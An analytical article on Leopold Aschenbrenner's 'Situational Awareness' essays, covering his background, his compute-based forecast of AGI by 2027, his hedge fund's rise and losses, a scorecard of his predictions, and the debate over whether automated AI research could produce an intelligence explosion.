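# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the case for a US government AGI project

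## The essays, their author and the argument in outline

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it online in June 2024, about two months after the company dismissed him. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the work of a skilled professional, by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by the end of the decade. He also forecast that the US government would take charge of developing these systems through a national effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which he called The Project.

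*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a series in five parts that runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words. Part I covers the path from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to AGI, and Part II the path from AGI to superintelligence. Part III covers four problems along the way: paying for and powering the computers, keeping spies out of the labs, controlling systems smarter than their overseers, and staying ahead of China. Part IV is about The Project, and a short Part V asks what follows if he is right. The title refers to perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, who he believed could see what was coming. He lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so readers can check most of the numbers but not the rumors about what the labs planned to build.

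### Four terms

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that training GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 2 OOMs more.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from more efficient training methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, Aschenbrenner counts it as one order of magnitude (OOM), the same as if the lab had used ten times as much computation.

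Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using tools or working as an agent. GPT-4 by itself solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real software engineering tasks. With the agent software from a product called Devin, it solved 14% to 23%.

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His example is a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents, messages its colleagues and works alone for weeks to finish a project. He also writes that such systems could do basically every job that people can do remotely, which is a higher standard than doing AI research. He connects the two by predicting that automated AI engineers would quickly solve whatever problems still prevented the automation of everything else. Anyone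 judging his 2027 forecast has to decide which standard to apply.

### How he came to the view

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and graduated from Columbia University in 2021, aged 19 and first in his class, with a degree in economics and mathematics-statistics. He had co-founded the university's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now.

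His first notable work belongs to that tradition. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper he circulated in 2019 while still a student, he asked whether economic growth makes human extinction more or less likely. New technology creates dangers, but a richer society spends more on safety, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and have more reason to pay to stay alive. In his model, with moderate parameters, the risk therefore rises, peaks and then falls, and humanity may now be near the peak, in a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through this period sooner and lowers the total risk over all time. But if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable however fast the economy grows.

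He later put the thesis more bluntly for a general audience: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." A forum post on that version, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that if the peak is high enough, hurrying over it may no longer be safer. He has kept to the idea in a new version with the economist Philip Trammell, which Marginal Revolution posted as *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). According to its abstract, the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

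In February 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He resigned with other members of the team that November, on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. By the following spring he was writing about AI, though not yet arguing that the government should take charge of it. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) he argued that far fewer people were working on controlling advanced AI than outsiders assumed, and that their research was not on track, but that the problem was solvable. A companion post, *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, added a competitive motive for solving it. The post argued that society would never let anyone deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so whoever wanted to deploy AGI first would have to make it safe.

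OpenAI hired Aschenbrenner in 2023 for its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. After a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system that April, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's defenses against Chinese and other foreign espionage were too weak. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He disputes this, saying he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, an account The New Atlantis retells in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He also says the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal; OpenAI says it was not.

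Aschenbrenner describes two changes of mind in the essays, one of them about timing. He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving this decade, and preferred to spread the probability over many decades. He now thinks he should spread it over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Nobody knows how many OOMs AGI will take, and the pace at which they are added varies greatly between periods. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI needs between 0 and 10 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely. At his estimated pace of about 5 OOMs in four years, half of the probability falls within those four years. At the pace of Moore's law, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade, the same half would be spread over 33 to 50 years.

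He argues that the fast pace cannot last, because spending on a single training cluster will run up against the size of the economy and chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once. He concludes that AGI either comes soon or may be a long way off. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, and claims only that the most likely single year is late in this decade or close to it. This is a good argument against treating every year as equally likely. But it assumes that reaching AGI depends on effective compute, and someone who thinks AGI is as likely to require 30 OOMs as 5 will get a much flatter probability distribution from the same reasoning.

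He also changed his mind about government. He describes himself as a believer in the private sector who would almost never favor heavy state involvement in an industry, and in *IV. The Project* he writes that he applied this view to AGI too, "until I joined an AI lab." He reports finding poor security, hardly any internal controls and ordinary commercial incentives there. He adds that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. His account is first-hand, but it comes from one side of an employment dispute that was partly about security.

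### The chain of premises

Put in order, the argument has six steps.

1. Effective compute and unhobbling keep growing on trend, and the result is AGI by about 2027.
2. AGI systems take over AI research, in enormous numbers.
3. They compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and superintelligence follows AGI within about a year or a few.
4. Superintelligence decides military power, so that a lead of even a few months could settle a conflict.
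5. Private labs can neither secure such a system against foreign spies nor safely command it.
6. The US government therefore takes over, in some form, between late 2026 and 2028.

The steps from trends to military power are forecasts, which later events can confirm or refute. The claim about private labs is partly factual, because it depends on whether a company can keep Chinese intelligence out. It also involves a question about legitimate power, namely whether a chief executive ought to hold a weapon of that kind, and here Aschenbrenner makes the value judgment that democratic governments should control the strongest military force. Throughout the series he also prefers an American-led coalition over China, and anyone who doesn't share that preference can accept every forecast and still reject the policy.

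Step 6 can be read as a prediction or a recommendation. Aschenbrenner says the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, and he calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive." He writes that libertarians are free to object, but officials in Washington will see a matter of national security and act accordingly. Yet in the same essay he repeatedly says that "we will need the government" and calls The Project the only sane option, so he also recommends it. The two claims need separate support, because whether a takeover will happen and whether it would be a good idea are different questions.

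The prediction and the recommendation also depend on the earlier steps in different ways. On Aschenbrenner's timeline, The Project begins before superintelligence, which he expects by 2030. Officials would therefore have to act on what they believed was coming, after some frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in a lab. The prediction could come true even if the forecasts behind it were wrong, as long as enough people in power believed them. But the recommendation is sound only if the forecasts are at least roughly right, including about timing. A critique published in Lawfare in August 2024 argues that ten more years would allow time for safety research and for building trust between states, and would make desperate measures to win a race by 2027 unnecessary.

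His confidence also rises along the chain, where one would expect it to fall. Early on, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but says the error bars are large and there is "a very real chance things stall out". By Part IV, he calls The Project "inevitable". On a charitable reading, he means that no government will leave the labs to it *if* they are building what they think they are building, but that condition is easy to lose sight of in the later essays.

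### Reception and the fund

The series quickly attracted readers. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that it relied on a lot of speculation but called it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another. Ivanka Trump publicly praised it. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, described its influence from Silicon Valley to Washington.

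Aschenbrenner also had a financial stake in his forecasts. At about the same time as he published the essays, he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which bought shares in companies that would profit from an AI boom. This worried some people in his old circle. One effective altruist, chanamessinger, wrote in *chanamessinger's shortform* that the fund made her nervous, though she expected the essays' influence on governments to matter more.

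The bet paid off very well for two years. The fund managed over $1.5 billion in October 2025 and $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Its leverage had reportedly reached as much as 400%, and when semiconductor shares fell, its banks demanded cash it did not have. The fund sold its leveraged stock positions at a discount to Ken Griffin's hedge fund, Citadel, and was left with about $10 billion. In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed major Wall Street banks about the fund, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026).

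The fund survived a 65% loss after fees in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Varun (2026) writes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* that it is still up 88.5% for the year because it had gained 439% before the crash. 晓静 (2026) reported in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that its disclosed stock holdings had shrunk to $1.58 billion by the end of September and that its largest private investment is in the AI lab Anthropic. Aschenbrenner has not softened his forecasts. In a 167-page letter to investors on November 24, 2026, he predicted superintelligence in 2028, and he told the New Yorker, for the profile *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), that next year would be the last in which modern life still feels "a little normal".

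A leveraged fund can fail even if its thesis is right, so the fund's performance is a poor test of the essays, though many people treated it as one in July 2026. If a fund's positions are worth four times its capital, a 25% fall in their price wipes it out, whatever those shares do in 2028. The crash shows bad risk management, and perhaps bad judgment about how other investors behave.

The fund's gains also prove less than they seem to. Shares in chipmakers and data-center suppliers rise when technology companies spend heavily, even if the spending is a mistake. The gains support his forecast of heavy investment, which most investors did not believe in 2024, but they are hardly evidence for the later steps in his argument. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, when the fund was near its height, found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come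 true or were on track, while most of his political prescriptions were unfulfilled or events had moved the other way. The fund had made its gains without the labs merging or Congress appropriating trillions of dollars.

Aschenbrenner profits when others come to share his view of AI spending, which is a reason to check his numbers. But his stake is weak evidence of bad faith, because he invested in line with his argument and had complained about OpenAI's security while he still worked there, before there was any fund to promote.

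## AGI by 2027: the calculation, the spending forecast and the record so far

To forecast AGI by 2027, Aschenbrenner starts by adding up how much effective compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he projects similar growth by the end of 2027, then asks what a second jump of that size would add to GPT-4, which he rates as about as able as a smart high-school student.

### The sum

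OpenAI used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, on estimates that Aschenbrenner takes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. He puts this at 3,000 to 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (Dividing his own figures gives 2,000 at the low end, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.)

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure because the leading labs have stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where most of the research was public, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Four years at that rate would add 2 OOMs, but Aschenbrenner counts only 1 to 2 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His reason is that GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and GPT-4 finished training in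 2022, so perhaps only two years of new methods went into GPT-4.

He also checks this against prices. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3. The cost of running a model rises roughly in line with its number of parameters, and under the standard recipe parameters grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. Since the price stayed about the same, better methods must have offset that increase, which suggests they supplied about half of the total growth in effective compute. He rightly calls this estimate naive, because some tricks make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

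Computation and algorithms together contributed 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner thinks computation will very likely add 2 more OOMs, and plausibly 3, over the following four years, to the end of 2027. He expects algorithms to add another 1 to 3. The total is 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess is about 5, a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab could then train an equivalent model in about a minute.

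Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than his own trend rates imply. Half an OOM a year from computation and another half from algorithms add up to 4 OOMs in four years, a factor of 10,000. The total reaches 5 only if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, as it does in his later essay on computing clusters. But the second jump then takes more than five years, while the first, from GPT-2's release to the end of GPT-4's training, took about three and a half.

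The slip amounts to about a year at Aschenbrenner's own pace, which hardly matters in a forecast this rough. A bigger problem is that the low end of his range, three orders of magnitude, is well below the 4.5 he gives as the minimum for the first jump, so by his own figures the second jump could be much smaller.

### From chatbots to agents

The total leaves out unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner has no good way to put on the same scale. His evidence that it matters comes from tests of several versions of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI first released succeeded on 20%. Tools, agent software and better training after release raised the figure to nearly 40%.

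Aschenbrenner expected three further changes to turn chatbots into coworkers. One was onboarding: he compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, who has not yet read the company's documents or met the team. He thought models that accept very long inputs could take all of that in. Another was the ability to use a computer as an employee does, with the same applications, messages and video calls.

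The third was time to think. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which Aschenbrenner equates to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He draws a comparison with the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If something similar held for language models, going from hundreds of tokens to millions, or 4 OOMs, would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

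This was probably the best prediction in the series. Within months, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. But he had recently left OpenAI and noted in the essay that people were already working on the problem, so he may have based the prediction on more than trendlines.

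### The data shortage

Aschenbrenner writes that the labs were running out of text to train on, and he takes this threat to the trend very seriously. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, holds about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Public code on GitHub amounts to a few trillion at most. A lab can train on the same text several times, but after about 16 passes the model gains almost nothing from further passes. He concedes that without something new, progress would level off however much the labs spent.

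Aschenbrenner bet that AI labs would find new training methods. A person works through a hard textbook slowly, discussing it and trying the exercises until one comes out right, whereas a model in training skims it once, so he thought there should be ways for models to learn more from the same text. He also pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It first imitated human experts, then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself, and he thought language models needed an equivalent of that second stage.

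Writing in Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*) argues that the analogy is weak because most tasks people want from a language model have no measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go. Kannegieter adds that experts never write down much of what they know, which matters because Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on models doing research.

Both were partly right. Labs kept improving their models, in large part through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. But the method has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Choosing a research direction is one such task.

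### From computation to ability

Even an accurate count of OOMs gives only an amount of computation, while the forecast is that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner connects the two with a chart that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an AI researcher.

The vertical axis measures effective compute, though critics object that it mixes computation with ability. Scores on many tests rise predictably with effective compute, and OpenAI found a steady trend on coding problems over a millionfold range of computation. But no known law gives the amount of effective compute at which a model can do a researcher's work. The school labels only imply an answer, because a reader who has accepted the first three levels will naturally expect a graduate at the next.

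The labels also fit badly. Kannegieter points out that GPT-4 could not reliably do arithmetic with long numbers, and that a high-school student can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. A more serious problem is that a preschooler becomes a researcher by learning and planning what to learn next, which GPT-2 could not do. Comparing models to people of increasing age therefore assumes the ability that is in dispute.

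The best reply is to drop the comparison with children, which Aschenbrenner himself calls flawed, and rely on the track record. When researchers published MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them, and a survey of machine-learning researchers predicted little progress. Models reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. Extending the trend line would have given a better forecast than most of the experts did. That is a good reason to expect further large gains, but it doesn't establish how many OOMs AGI requires, and the 2027 date depends on that number.

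Aschenbrenner named in advance the obstacles he expected unhobbling to remove, including limits on memory, long reasoning and computer use, so people could check whether removing them helped. Longer reasoning clearly did help. If he had left the obstacles vague, his argument would have a serious fault, because he could explain away any failure. When GPT-4 failed at something any teenager can do, he could say that it had the raw intelligence but something else was holding it back.

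Kannegieter's boldest claims have held up less well than Aschenbrenner's. Kannegieter wrote flatly that language models can't reason. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060, a date that now looks much too late.

### Chips, power and money

A forecast of computation also implies a forecast of the buildings, power plants and money needed to supply it. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the GPT-4 cluster, which Aschenbrenner estimates was equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote. It then projects growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM), or roughly threefold, a year. He expects total AI investment to grow more slowly, doubling each year.

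| Year | Largest cluster, in H100 equivalents | Cost of that cluster | Power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

On this path, investment passes $1 trillion a year in 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4%. Aschenbrenner considers the British railway boom of the 1840s a better precedent, because private investors spent a total of about 40% of one year's British GDP over a decade. The 2030 cluster alone would use more than a fifth of current US electricity. He doubts that AGI needs a cluster that large, and thinks one costing $100 billion or less would probably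 be enough.

Companies will spend on this scale only if earlier spending pays off, so he also forecasts revenue. OpenAI's annual run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He projects a run rate of $10 billion by early 2025, and then $100 billion at one of the large technology companies by the middle of 2026. If revenue keeps doubling every six months, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which would put the $100 billion mark in the autumn of 2026, slightly later than he forecasts. He considers $100 billion within reach because a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers, at $100 a month each, would bring in more than that in a year.

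Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the hardest part. US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, and he proposed natural gas as the quick solution. By his estimate, 40 drilling rigs could supply enough gas for the 100 GW cluster in less than a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build.

### The dated claims

The table below compares his forecasts with what happened. The GPQA scores come from *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and most of the 2025 figures come from company statements. GPQA is a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists score about 80% in their own fields.

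| Forecast | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA falls within a generation or two of models | Best score rose from about 60% in 2024 to 94% in 2026 | Met |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents around 2024 | xAI opened one in July 2024 | Met |
| Cluster of 1 million, using 1 GW, around 2026 | Largest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 in mid-2025, against about 300,000 on trend | Behind in 2025 |
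| $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Four companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, most of it on AI | On course in 2025 |
| OpenAI at a $10 billion run rate by early 2025 | Reached in June 2025; Microsoft's AI business was at $13 billion in January | Missed by months |
| One large technology company at $100 billion around mid-2026 | Highest at any company was about $60 billion in March 2026 | Probably missed |
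| Over $1 trillion of investment a year by 2027 | | Not yet due |
| About 5 OOMs over GPT-4, and AGI, by the end of 2027 | | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was wrong by less than a factor of two, which is respectable for a prediction of tenfold growth in about a year and a half. Even so, to get from $60 billion to $100 billion by the end of June, a company would have had to double its revenue about every four months, faster than he assumed. The investment forecast looks even stronger, because the four companies needed to raise their 2025 spending by only a little over half to reach $500 billion by themselves.

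Compute has grown less steadily than his straight line implies. Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the trend, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an OOM below it. The other half of the calculation is the gains from algorithms, which nobody outside the labs can properly check because the labs keep them secret.

Aschenbrenner was right that power would be a bottleneck and that companies would turn to natural gas. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5 GW site in Louisiana, and that over 250 GW of new gas capacity was in the US pipeline. But the wait for large gas turbines had grown to as much as six years, and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. He had identified turbines as the harder part but thought two years was enough. Any gas-powered 10 GW cluster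 in 2028 will depend heavily on turbines already ordered.

His clearest technical mistake was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He expected them to have a much harder time competing once the labs kept their methods secret, but DeepSeek released R1 openly only months after o1 and spent a fraction of what the leading American labs were spending.

### His own test

Benchmarks and budgets are indirect evidence. Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether AI can do an AI researcher's whole job, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, comes fairly close to measuring that. The company estimated how often its coding agents finish real research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’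 Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. Even so, when asked a hypothetical question in a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

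In October, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours. An agent that can work alone for weeks would have to complete much longer tasks. A three-week project takes 120 working hours, which is 40 times as long, or a little over five doublings. METR's original measurements showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months. At that pace, agents would succeed about half the time on three-week projects around the middle of 2028, slightly after Aschenbrenner's date. This calculation is crude because it joins two different measures, and an agent that succeeds half the time can't fully do the job. But it shows that his forecast was not absurd, though it could still prove wrong.

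The estimate could err in either direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, because they think AI is already speeding up AI research. On the other side, models are weaker at work that is hard to check, as Kannegieter's point about AlphaGo would suggest. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the old ones. Newsroom America reports that progress on checkable work was still exponential, but that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

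People at OpenAI still supply much of that judgment. Fortune (2026) reported in September that they set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November the company still described humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's (2026) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. By Aschenbrenner's standard, then, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, and his forecast has about a year left.

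## From AGI to superintelligence, and whether it could be controlled

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could follow AGI quickly because AI only has to master AI research first, not every job. People do that research entirely on computers, where they read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. Some of the biggest advances of the past decade were also very simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output, so he thinks AI should be able to do every part of the job before long.

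### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the automated workforce starts with tens of millions of chips in 2027, each equivalent to an A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for about $1 an hour. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match 167 million human researchers working day and night, which he rounds up to 200 million. He then reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

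The figure is very rough. He guesses the 100 tokens a minute from the speed of a person's inner monologue, and he assumes the price of a token stays about the same while models become far more capable. If a model needed 10,000 tokens to do what a person does in a minute, the same chips would do the work of only a million researchers.

Aschenbrenner says the exact number of automated researchers hardly matters, and he is right, because he assumes only a modest speedup relative to the increase in research effort. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. With 100 million automated ones, each soon working at least ten times as fast as a human, research effort would rise about a millionfold. Yet he assumes that algorithms would improve only ten times as fast, at 5 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, or a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. If the pace rose as a fixed power of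 effort, he would be assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by just 12%.

He also gives a slower timetable, in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. In 2026/27, AI that does most of an engineer's job makes the work 1.5 to 2 times faster. In 2027/28, systems that can do over 90% of research raise the pace of progress more than threefold. In 2028/29, full automation raises it more than tenfold, and superintelligence follows.

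### What could slow it down

Aschenbrenner considers scarce compute the most important bottleneck. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and many might have to wait their turn. His friend James Bradbury argues that if extra researchers were so valuable, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning would contribute more to progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks they contribute so little because they don't have the chips.

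Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and didn't know the labs' unpublished methods. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far less compute. Colleagues at the labs told him that most projects would need 3 to 10 times less if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. The reply about academics is reasonable, but the savings are an informal guess, and only the top of that range reaches the tenfold gain he needs.

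Tasks that are hard to automate are another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go at most ten times faster. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning but expects a delay of only a couple of years, until better models can do the remaining tasks. Software companies may already have hit this limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

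Aschenbrenner worries least about physical limits. He needs only 5 more orders of magnitude of training efficiency. There is probably room for that, since researchers found about as many in the previous decade and people learn from far less data than models do. Another 25 would be impossible, because a lab could then train GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations.

### When ideas get harder to find

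As researchers use up the easy discoveries, each further gain takes more work. Aschenbrenner accepts this too. The pace of research then depends on whether progress enlarges the AI workforce faster than the work gets harder.

He estimates this from recent history. At half an OOM a year, algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years. Over the same period, a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold, and surely much less than a hundredfold. If AI does the research, algorithms that are 100 times more efficient let the same chips run 100 times as many researchers, but the next hundredfold gain requires only ten times as many. Each round of progress therefore makes a bigger one possible. The ratio here is 2, because 1 OOM of growth in researchers produced 2 OOMs of progress, and progress accelerates by itself whenever the ratio is above 1.

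But the labs were also buying chips. By Aschenbrenner's own trend, computation grew a hundredfold in those four years, and some of the improvement in algorithms came from experiments that the new chips made possible. If researchers and chips contributed equally, research input grew by 1.5 OOMs, the average of 1 for researchers and 2 for chips, and each OOM of input yielded 1.33 OOMs of progress. During an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers multiplies but the number of chips hardly changes, so each extra OOM of researchers yields half as much progress, 0.67 OOMs. Because this is less than 1, the chain reaction dies out.

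On these numbers, the intelligence explosion sustains itself only if researchers account for more than two-thirds of the progress in algorithms, and nobody knows whether they do. Aschenbrenner points out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This doesn't change the threshold, because algorithms were already having this effect during the four years he measures.

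His fallback argument is stronger than the estimate. Even if the chain reaction dies out, a millionfold increase in researchers could bring many OOMs of progress first. If thinking and experiments get equal credit for progress, the increase would multiply total research input a thousandfold. But this assumes that thinking can always replace experiments at the same rate. If every idea needs a test and there are only enough chips for a limited number of tests, most of the 100 million researchers add nothing.

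The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labs could easily substitute researchers for compute, which supports Aschenbrenner. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, researchers and compute became complements, so a shortage of chips could prevent an intelligence explosion. The data cover only four companies and can't show which model is right.

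Tom Davidson, whose earlier growth modeling Aschenbrenner cites, made a forecast in 2025 with Tom Houlden at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They gave about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They count progress from both chips and algorithms, and on that scale Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs equal about five years of progress. They therefore consider his main forecast a serious possibility, though they are less confident in it than he is.

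### The speed-up by late 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues base their forecast for 2027 largely on this estimate. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

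Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration, which it meets if progress reaches twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it.

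If METR is right, AI development is ahead of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, in which AI only makes engineers' work 1.5 to 2 times faster at this stage. Overall progress is harder to speed up, because about half of it comes from more chips. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as before.

Aschenbrenner uses the same estimate in his investor letter of November 2026. According to 晓静, he says algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expects 2027 to bring between two and six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of three. He also expects AI to speed up the supply of computing power from 2028 by designing chips and running robots that build data centers. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter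 as a sign of how much Silicon Valley and Wall Street disagree about AI.

According to the letter, Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, and its agents work 19 hours for every hour of human research. METR estimates that the company's pace has only doubled, though these figures sound like an explosion. A lab can evidently produce many times more code and still be held back by a lack of something else, such as chips, human judgment or good ideas.

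The new forecasts also provide less independent support than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues all rely on METR's estimate for a single company. Forecasters in this group have overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

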